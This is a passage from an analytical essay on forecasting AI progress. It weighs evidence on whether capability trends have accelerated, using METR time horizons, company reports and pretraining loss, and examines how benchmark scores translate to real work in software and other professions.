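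Growth in the supply of chips has already slowed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. That halves the growth rate from 2.6 doublings a year to 1.3, much as in the example. Yet METR's horizons grew faster after 2024 than before. Chip sales don't measure the computing power used for any one model, and companies can shift chips between uses, but a forecast based only on chip sales would have wrongly predicted that horizon growth would slow.

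One such shift may explain part of the faster growth. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that companies were rapidly increasing the computing they use for reinforcement learning until it matched the amount they use for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. A company that starts with 1% as much reinforcement learning as pretraining can increase it tenfold a year for two years. After that the two are equal, and reinforcement learning can't keep growing much faster than the company's total computing. By the essay's estimate, if this is the cause, the whole episode moves the long-run trend in time horizons forward by less than a year. In that case, a forecaster should raise the trend line once and then return to its old slope.

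### Erdil's case for starting from the task

Past scores are no help with abilities that AI lacks altogether. For these, Erdil proposed in March 2025 that forecasters reason from what a task requires: how much computing the brain uses for it, how much training data exists, and how expensive it is to get a reward signal, meaning a reliable mark of success to train on. He argued that four things should be enough for AI to match people at any mental task:

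1. About 10¹⁵ operations per second while running, a common estimate for the brain.

2. About 10²⁴ operations of training, which is what a brain performs in a billion seconds, or roughly 30 years.

3. A learning algorithm as good as the one evolution found.

4. As much data as a person takes in over a lifetime.

Erdil thought that for most tasks, AI developers lacked only the algorithm. To estimate when they might find it, he put an upper limit of 10⁴⁵ operations on the search, based on how much computing evolution could physically have done. Developers had so far used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations in total. Erdil treated each power of ten between that total and the limit as equally likely to be the amount needed. He expected the total to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade, which covers three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten. This gives a 16–20% chance of finding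 the algorithm by then, which he halved to 10% to allow for errors in the model. He argued that the true figure should be significantly higher, because companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

His main evidence is the poor record of people who based their forecasts on what AI could do at the time. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far the field had come in 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that human-level AI was a century or more away. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years.

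Neither forecast extended a measured trend, however. Hanson used experts' impressions. Acemoglu combined estimates of which tasks existing AI could take over and how much money that would save, which in effect assumes that AI's abilities won't change. Such cases are good evidence against assuming that future AI will be a better version of today's, but they provide little evidence about extrapolating repeated measurements of one ability, which Erdil accepts is often reliable.

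Erdil's own estimate also depends heavily on its assumptions. It treats each power of ten as equally likely, which nothing in the data supports, and lowering the limit from 10⁴⁵ to 10⁴⁰ would raise the chance to as much as 30%. It also assumes that computing will grow a thousandfold by 2030, which is itself a forecast. His method is most useful for judging which abilities are likely to come sooner. His emphasis on reward signals has held up well, because the clearest speed-ups since then have been in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

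### Testing for a change of pace

When the causes of a trend change, its slope should change too, but people can easily see a change in slope where there is none. In a discussion titled *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one participant proposed checking whether a broken line fits METR's data better than a straight one. Another replied that a broken line always fits better, because its extra parameter can be used to hit the last point exactly. A better fit is therefore not enough on its own to show that the trend changed.

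1. Charge the broken line for its extra parameters. A line with one bend has two more than a straight line, the date of the bend and the second slope. A common penalty, the Bayesian information criterion or BIC, prefers the broken line only if it reduces the sum of squared errors by enough to justify them. With eight points, the reduction has to be at least 41%. With 30 points, 20% is enough.

2. Allow for having chosen the date after seeing the data. If a forecaster tries ten possible dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40% if the ten tests were independent. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. The usual remedy is simulation. The forecaster generates thousands of artificial series that follow one straight line with realistic scatter, searches each for its best break,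 and counts how often the improvement is as large as in the real data.

3. Try a jump as well as a bend. After a one-time jump worth six months of progress, AI stays six months ahead of the old line. If the pace doubles instead, the lead grows by a year every year. The two can look alike for the first few models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asked which of them Claude Mythos Preview represented, and a single model could not supply the answer.

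4. Write down both forecasts and wait for new points. The models that first suggested a break can't also confirm it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) comes close to this standard. The researchers fitted eight curves to each of four measures: Epoch AI's capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on the WeirdML benchmark. They compared the curves by hindcasting, mainly over the six months after a cutoff date that they moved forward one model at a time. They also checked whether leaving out any single observation changed which curve did best.

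Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Two separate lines described each of these best, one for reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems at length, and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no change of pace. This may be because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused their training on, but the series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

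Splitting the data by type of model is better than searching for the date with the best fit, because the split corresponds to a known change in how companies build AI. It doesn't remove hindsight entirely, since the success of reasoning models was well known by 2026. Several accelerating curves also did nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch AI could not give a precise new rate. The evidence is good enough for a forecaster to stop extending the pre-2024 line for coding and mathematics, but it is much weaker for work that a program can't grade.

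### METR's review of Anthropic

A further speed-up may have begun in late 2025, and the evidence comes from inside one company. On 5 November 2026, METR published a review of research at Anthropic. Its staff worked there for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores (including those of unreleased models), training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

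METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On the chart that dprkay redrew, the newer line rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 15 points a year. After six months, forecasts from the two slopes would differ by 7 points, as large as the gap between Claude 3.6 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so scores from new models should soon make clear which slope is closer.

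The interval doesn't include all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Starting from 15 points a year, a factor of 1.1 means about 17 points in the next year, and a factor of 2.9 means about 44.

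Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR itself raised. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its researchers guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in research, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) repeats the number, qualified with "could be". Taken literally, the estimate means that without AI's help Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. METR called the estimate substantially uncertain and thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025,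 when the acceleration began.

Anthropic's staff reported far higher figures for their own work in informal polls. Users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. Suppose half of a research project's time goes to steps that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half goes to steps it doesn't speed up, such as waiting for a training run. The project then takes 54% of the original time, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that such surveys mostly capture "vibes" and don't correspond clearly to any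 particular kind of speed-up.

Outsiders can't check most of this because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive, but it means forecasters can only partly examine the slope of the trend and have to take its cause on trust.

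For forecasts beyond the next year, the cause of the trend matters more than its slope. If AI's help with research is causing the acceleration, better models should speed up research further, and even the newer trend line may be too flat. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review, and thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

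### Other explanations for the same speed-up

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, the blogger nostalgebraist gives a simpler account of METR's finding. The 2024 speed-up in Epoch AI's index came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing similar. Progress in Anthropic's models then sped up in late 2025, also by about a factor of two. Each company sped up once, so the leading edge of AI as a whole is not moving four times as fast as before 2024. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's speed-up, a year later than at OpenAI. Nobody credited AI assistants for the 2024 speed-up, because they were not yet good enough to help much.

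The explanation from nostalgebraist, a one-time change in training methods, fits the public data well and explains why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. It also leads to a different forecast, in which progress follows a new straight line at best and returns to a slower pace if the gains run out. METR's staff had seen internal evidence when they settled on AI as the main cause, which deserves some weight, but nostalgebraist's explanation doesn't require a new cause.

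The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer another rival explanation, which is that inputs are rising. METR excluded only faster growth in training compute, but a company can also hire more researchers, buy more practice tasks for its models, or run more experiments. dprkay points out that two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. dprkay guesses that the number of people working on capabilities grows by 1.5 to 2 times a year.

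If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need to keep adding researchers just to hold its pace steady. Growth in staff or other inputs explains an acceleration only if those inputs grew faster than the difficulty. Such an acceleration ends when the company can no longer keep increasing its inputs, and a shortage of experienced researchers could limit its hiring.

AI's help is partly an input too, because companies pay for it. By dprkay's reading of OpenAI's figures, the heaviest AI users among its researchers were using about $7,500 of AI a day at list prices in August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, dprkay thinks only a few more doublings are affordable. So even if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, the acceleration could still depend on spending that can't keep growing at that rate for long.

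### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Another change of pace appeared in prediction loss, a measure that doesn't use test tasks. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code after pretraining. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

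In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one break to the losses of 13 of these models for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the new pace and in almost three years at the old one.

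The acceleration is also surprising because the yearly fall in loss should get smaller over time. When effective compute grows steadily, the gap between the loss and its floor normally shrinks by a constant percentage each year, so the same percentage removes less as the gap narrows.

But the factor of seven depends on the slow years as much as on the fast ones. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI is widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, ordinary progress accumulated while OpenAI fixed its pretraining, and its effects then appeared within months, together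 with those of computing power that was already available.

If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either segment. Cotra and Denain's two slopes imply a total fall in loss of about 0.18 between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026, or 0.05 a year. The recent pace is about three times that average. Once the backlog is gone, the loss should fall more slowly again, though perhaps not as slowly as in the years when pretraining was stuck. OpenAI gives a similar explanation. In a footnote, it attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing and less to automation, though it adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

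The measurements are also in doubt. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact, and that OpenAI admits it set aside little text for the test. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change could hide some of the earlier progress and make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It would not by itself produce the steep fall in 2026.

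A faster fall in loss doesn't bring an equally large change in ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), answered OpenAI by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining that loss is an incomplete measure because it does not depend on reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

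| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. Someone who tracked only loss would have missed the whole speed-up of 2024 and ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. In 2026 they could make the opposite mistake and overestimate progress, since loss may now be falling quickly while gains from reinforcement learning slow down. A forecaster should use the new loss trend to forecast loss, and check any claim about overall ability against a measure taken after all training is finished.

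### A steady index at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. Its internal index of 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). That is 1.3 times as fast, but the difference was not statistically significant. The company's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, was above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to greater investment and more computing.

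A non-significant result doesn't show that the pace stayed the same. DeepMind had only about six months of data after its break date, too little to rule out a moderate speed-up. Also, 1.3 is close to the 1.4 that METR found when it included all developers. The April date is some months later than the breaks in Anthropic's index and OpenAI's loss. If DeepMind's own pace had changed in late 2025, some of the faster months would be in the "before" period and make the difference look smaller.

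AI already wrote more than three-quarters of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to work on most code changes. The share that staff handed over to AI completely rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. Within weeks, the company's leaders were making stronger claims about AI's role. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains.

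Both statements could be true. AI might contribute more to research each year while the index keeps rising at the same rate, if the other causes are getting weaker or new improvements are getting harder to find. In that case the index keeps its pace only because AI's help is growing, and extending the line assumes that this growth will continue. The October report gives a forecaster no strong reason to abandon DeepMind's earlier slope for the next few models, but because Argon was above the line, a second forecast with a higher starting point is worthwhile.

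## Going from test results to claims about real work

Forecasts of AI progress often end with a claim about jobs or research based on a rising test score, as Shumer's essay does when it moves from software to law, medicine and finance. That claim can be wrong even if the forecaster measured the score well and the trend continues. The usual tests differ from paid work in three ways. Their tasks are tidier than most of what people do at work, the best-known time horizons are measured at only a 50% success rate, and most of the tasks involve software.

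A gap can affect the level of a trend or its slope. Suppose AI's time horizon at work is always the same fraction of its horizon on tests. On a log scale the two trends are then parallel lines, and AI reaches any given task length later at work than on the test:

delay = doubling time × log₂(gap)

At METR's doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, a fourfold gap between test results and real work means a delay of 8.6 months, and a 33-fold gap means about 22 months. If the gap is widening, the test trend also overstates how fast AI is improving at real work, and the delay grows the further ahead the forecast goes.

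### Tidy tasks and messy ones

Kwa and colleagues, who introduced METR's time horizons, listed five ways their tasks differ from real ones. A program can score every task, and the AI never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks limit its resources, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the AI changes it. Lee adds that tasks in a real workplace depend on other tasks, goals shift during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

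Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the best-known critique of METR's chart, starts from these differences. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been METR's main result. Even the messier half was fairly tidy, since no task scored above 8 out of 16, whereas the researchers put writing a good research paper at 9 to 15. But they also found that, up to early 2025, success rates had risen about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, though from a lower level.

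Witkin also objects to how METR measured human times and to its use of public tasks. METR recruited its testers mainly through its staff's professional contacts, and had 286 successful attempts for 97 tasks, or about three each. It paid testers by the hour, which rewards slowness, though it also paid bonuses for speed. Of the 35 task families Witkin could identify, 11 had public solutions and another 10 were public without solutions, so models might have memorized some answers.

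Thomas Kwa of METR accepts that the level of the time horizon is imprecise but defends the slope of the trend. The tasks cover a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths, he argues, so even fairly large errors in the human times barely change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this. Memorization is harder to dismiss, since leaving out the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the chart about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That is fair if it means a 12-hour horizon doesn't describe what AI can do in an office, but it understates the evidence about the pace of progress.

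The maintainers of software projects, who would have to use the repairs, provide more direct evidence. They would have rejected about half of the test-passing repairs that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, according to METR's *Notas de investigación*, a list of its shorter studies. An agent that passes 80% of the benchmark might therefore produce an acceptable repair about 40% of the time. METR notes that agents might do better with the human feedback that a programmer at work would normally give.

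Productivity is even harder to infer from a benchmark. METR's *Investigación*, a list of its main reports, includes a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects with and without the AI tools of early 2025. They took 19% longer with the tools, although they believed they had been faster. By 2026, AI use had become so common that the developers and tasks still available for comparison in a second study were no longer typical. METR then surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR doubts that the effect is this large, and the earlier trial gives some reason to doubt self-reports.

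METR's pilot study of November 2026 randomly assigned people to the new Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to give up AI. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would directly measure how fast AI is becoming more useful, at least for that task.

### How often the work has to be right

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's original horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. This gap is one of Marcus's main objections to METR's chart. After the result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, he wrote that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. His earlier piece, *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care that went into METR's tasks but complained that METR's blog and tweets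 dropped the paper's qualifications.

On reliability, METR largely agrees with Marcus. Kwa has written that people can't necessarily hand a model every task shorter than its horizon, and that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, estimated how a one-hour horizon would shrink under stricter standards. Going from 50% to 80% success multiplies the odds by four and cuts the horizon to about a quarter. If the horizon keeps shrinking in proportion to the odds, a 99% success rate, or odds of 99 to 1, gives a horizon of about 36 seconds. This is only a rough extrapolation, since METR can't measure a 99% horizon with its tasks.

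How reliable an AI needs to be depends mostly on how easily someone can check its work. Suppose a task takes a person *h* hours, checking the AI's attempt takes *c* hours, and the AI succeeds with probability *p*. If the person redoes every failure, they spend an average of *c* + (1 − *p*)*h* hours per task, which is less than *h* whenever *p* is greater than *c*/*h*. For a five-hour task with a one-hour check, any success rate above 20% saves time, and a 50% success rate cuts the average from 5 hours to 3.5.

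If nobody can check the result, each failure instead causes damage worth *L* hours of work. Using the AI is then worthwhile only if the expected damage, (1 − *p*)*L*, is less than the *h* hours of work saved. If *L* is 50 times *h*, the success rate *p* has to exceed 98%. The same AI can therefore be very useful to a programmer with good automatic tests and useless to someone whose mistakes are discovered years later.

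People make mistakes too, so AI shouldn't be judged against perfection. Ho notes that METR's human testers completed only about half of the hour-long tasks, though many lacked the right expertise or gave up early, partly because of how METR paid them.

On METR's tests, the 80% horizons have so far grown at a similar rate to the 50% horizons, as Witkin acknowledges, and are usually four to six times shorter. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, the 80% horizon looks likely to reach a given length 9 to 11 months after the 50% horizon does. Nobody knows how long the 98% or 99% horizons are, or how fast they are growing.

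Marcus also expected Claude Mythos Preview to score below 20%, and perhaps below 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete freelance projects to a client's standard. This prediction concerns only the level of the score, so it could have been right even if scores had risen quickly. The best AI agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025, so a score of 10% in May 2026 would have been a fourfold rise in seven months.

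### Horizons in other fields

METR applied its method to nine other benchmarks in July 2025, covering scientific reasoning, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. Horizons generally grew at rates similar to the seven-month doubling time it had found for software, but their levels were very different. Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics were close to those in software, while those for visual computer use, where the AI must read a screen and click on things, were 40 to 100 times shorter. This is partly because models see poorly. If a gap of that size stayed constant, it would delay a forecast by 23 to 29 months at the current doubling time.

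Ho gives the example of OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. People scored about 73% on it and typically took under two minutes per task, while the best AI system of May 2025 scored a little over 40%. Chess shows the opposite gap. Tamay Besiroglu, another AI researcher, calculated that chess results would have given early-1990s computers a time horizon of hours or days. Few people would now use those results to forecast when computers could do office work.

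Researchers disagree about whether the slopes match outside these benchmarks. In a comment on Ho's essay, Kwa wrote that rates of improvement also varied significantly between fields, but predicted that tests closer to economic value would be harder by a constant factor and that performance on them would improve at similar rates. Another commenter expected slower improvement on those tests.

METR's nine benchmarks can't settle this, because their answers or outcomes are fairly easy to score, unlike those of much paid work. As Kwa points out, AI companies can train a model on anything a program can grade. Performance on the benchmarks may therefore be improving at similar rates because companies can use the same training method for all of them.

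In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues test some of the abilities that such benchmarks leave out. Some of the tasks require judgment and matter for automating AI research. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But on tasks that a program can check, progress remained exponential. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the failures on open-ended tasks.

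The failed designs are good evidence that the software horizons don't describe research as a whole. But like the early GPT models' zeros on ARC-AGI-2, they don't show how fast models are improving. To measure that, METR would need to give the same tasks to later models, and preferably grade the designs more finely than "useful" or "not useful".

In July 2026, METR proposed a finer-grained measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed takes people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. Six models could each spend up to $10,000 trying to improve a recent record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved nothing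 beyond random noise, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

That is clear progress between generations, but it amounts to about 20 hours of human work. In another METR project, MirrorCode, AI agents completed coding tasks estimated to take people weeks, including rebuilding a program of 16,000 lines. An agent rebuilding a program can compare its copy with the original at every step. In the speedrun, as in most research, nobody knows in advance which idea will work. A single time horizon therefore hides large differences between tasks, even within computing.

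### What OpenAI's agents finish

AI companies can also measure success on the tasks their own employees hand over. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, has the most detailed figures so far:

| Estimated human time | Completed unaided, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages hide wide differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*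 reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

So some of the lowest rates are for writing software, where AI's test results are among the most impressive. The comparison isn't exact, because the categories may contain tasks of different lengths, but it is evidence against treating "coding" as one ability that AI either has or lacks.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, the rates above would give an average of 52%. If researchers learned what the agents were good at and delegated four monitoring tasks for every serving-code task, the average would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. But OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration*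 (2026), found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would hide some of the improvement if those tasks were also harder for their length.

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to read the sessions and judge whether the agent had done what the researcher wanted, leaving out cases with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. The November figures count only tasks that agents completed on their own, so they are better suited to forecasting automation.

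Anthropic's nearest equivalent to OpenAI's 46% uses a different definition. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, meaning it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the measured tasks ran without supervision, so the two figures can't be compared.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

Google DeepMind published a similar chart of success by task length when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares both companies' data with benchmark-based forecasts. He estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times longer, or about 8.8 and 6.2 hours. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high,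 and argues that the gap is growing.

The size of the gap depends on long estimates that are themselves extrapolations. Naam converts scores on a capability index into time horizons, using a rule that every five points double the 80% horizon, so an error of five points would halve or double the gap. The longest 80% horizon he shows from METR's own tests is Claude Mythos Preview's 4 hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

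The two sides also probably measure human time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the code, while estimates for a company's internal tasks more naturally assume someone who knows it well. Naam says this difference could account for a factor of up to 10, and METR's own small comparison found factors of 5 to 18. Dividing by 10 reduces the gaps to factors of about 3.3 and 4.1, which shortens the delay from nearly two years to seven to nine months.

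Naam raised OpenAI's figure because some requests are ambiguous or impossible and some failures come from faulty tools. He found that this uncertainty didn't change any of his overall conclusions much. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to such failures. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check of whether the gap is widening. The table below uses the same kind of logistic curve as METR and assumes typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups of tasks. For illustration, the lower two rows assume that 15% of requests were impossible in both months and count success only on the rest.

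| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, all requests | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80%, all requests | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50%, possible requests only | 65 minutes | 3 hours 31 minutes | 4 months |
| 80%, possible requests only | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 7 months |

At 50% success, AI's horizon on OpenAI's real tasks has grown about as fast as METR's trend, which doubles every 4.3 months. At 80% it has grown more slowly, as Naam says, but how much more slowly depends on what share of requests are impossible, which nobody outside OpenAI can measure. The 16 minutes in the second row matches Naam's figure partly by luck, since his includes an upward adjustment. The 80% rows are also less reliable because they extend a curve from tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of minutes. None of the rows has a margin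 of error because there are only two groups of tasks per month.

The data so far therefore support a large gap in level between tests and real work, and a similar slope at 50% success. They suggest that the gap is widening at 80% success, but seven months of figures with a changing mix of tasks aren't enough to establish this. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't be used to estimate a slope.

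A forecast of when AI will complete 40-hour tasks with 80% reliability shows how much depends on this:

| Assumption | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time | 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work matches the benchmark-based estimate | 8.8 hours | 4.3 months | July 2027 |
| The 33-fold gap stays constant | 16 minutes | 4.3 months | May 2029 |
| The gap widens | 16 minutes | 7 months | early 2031 |
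| The gap widens fast | 16 minutes | 19 months | about 2038 |

If the 33-fold gap stays constant, it delays the forecast date by 22 months. A doubling time of 7 months instead of 4.3 adds nearly as much delay again, and one of 19 months puts the date more than a decade away. For improving such a forecast, measuring the same work again next year is therefore more useful than refining the estimate of today's gap.

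### From coding to law, medicine and finance

The claim that success in coding predicts success in law, medicine or finance depends on how fast models improve in those fields, and nobody has published a comparable series of results for them. To test it, researchers would have to collect real assignments from lawyers, doctors or analysts, time practitioners on them, and give the same assignments to models released over several years. Other practitioners would have to judge the results without knowing who produced them, and record serious errors separately from clumsy ones. The researchers would also need to know how long it takes to check the work, because that determines whether the relevant time horizon is the one at a 50%, 80% or 98% success rate.

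METR's nine benchmarks don't cover any of these professions. The closest thing to the required test is OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, which covers assignments from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Experienced professionals compare an AI's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. They rated GPT-5's work at least as good as the human's in 39% of comparisons. For GPT-5.2, released four months later, the figure was 71%.

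GDPval's results are evidence that recent progress extends well beyond software. But GDPval supplies the necessary files and instructions with each assignment. It also measures how often AI wins a comparison, not how long a task it can complete or how often it makes a disastrous mistake. For a lawyer, missing a filing deadline can matter much more than losing a few comparisons on style.

Missing context is another obstacle. Ho went through emails he had received and asked why AI had not written the replies automatically. Current models could write a plausible answer to any of them, but a good answer required knowing what he had said in an earlier conversation, what he thought of a project, or what kind of work he wanted. A lawyer advising on a contract needs similar knowledge about the client. Giving AI that knowledge may require recording meetings and changing privacy rules, however good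 the model is. Ho also cites an estimate that only about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely, so a trend in computer work doesn't cover most tasks.

The slopes may also differ because these professions offer fewer reliable reward signals for training. Automated tests can check code within seconds, but it may take years for a court case to reveal that a contract was badly drafted, and a patient may recover despite the wrong treatment. Some parts of each profession are easy to check, such as whether a cited case exists, a drug dose is within the permitted range or a set of accounts balances. A forecaster could reasonably apply the coding trend to those parts first, starting from a measured level in that profession, and use a wider range of slopes for advice and diagnosis.

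## Testing the method on past forecasts of AI progress

A forecaster can test an extrapolation method without waiting years by running hindcasts like those on the 62 technologies. For AI results, this takes six steps.

1. Write down the method first, including which models count, the scale, the curve and how to set the interval.

2. Choose a cutoff date and discard everything later, including later corrections to earlier results.

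3. Fit the curve and forecast a fixed distance ahead, such as six months, with an interval.

4. Compare the forecast with the best measured result at that date.

5. Move the cutoff forward and repeat until the data run out.

6. Put some very simple methods through the same test and compare the scores.

The second step is hard because hindsight can affect both the data and the choice of method. METR's January 2026 revision lowered the time horizon of the March 2023 GPT-4 by 35%, so a hindcast from 2023 that starts from the revised figure uses information nobody had then. Someone who tries 20 curves and keeps the one with the best hindcasts has again fitted the method to past data, and needs to test that curve on dates not used to choose it.

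### Scoring a forecast

For quantities that grow exponentially, it is convenient to measure forecast error in doublings, as log₂(forecast/result). A forecast of half the true value scores −1, and one of twice the true value scores +1. Percentage error is lopsided, because a forecast ten times too low is off by 90% and one ten times too high is off by 900%. Multiplying the error in doublings by the doubling time shows how early or late the forecast was. With METR's doubling time of 131 days, an error of one doubling is about four months.

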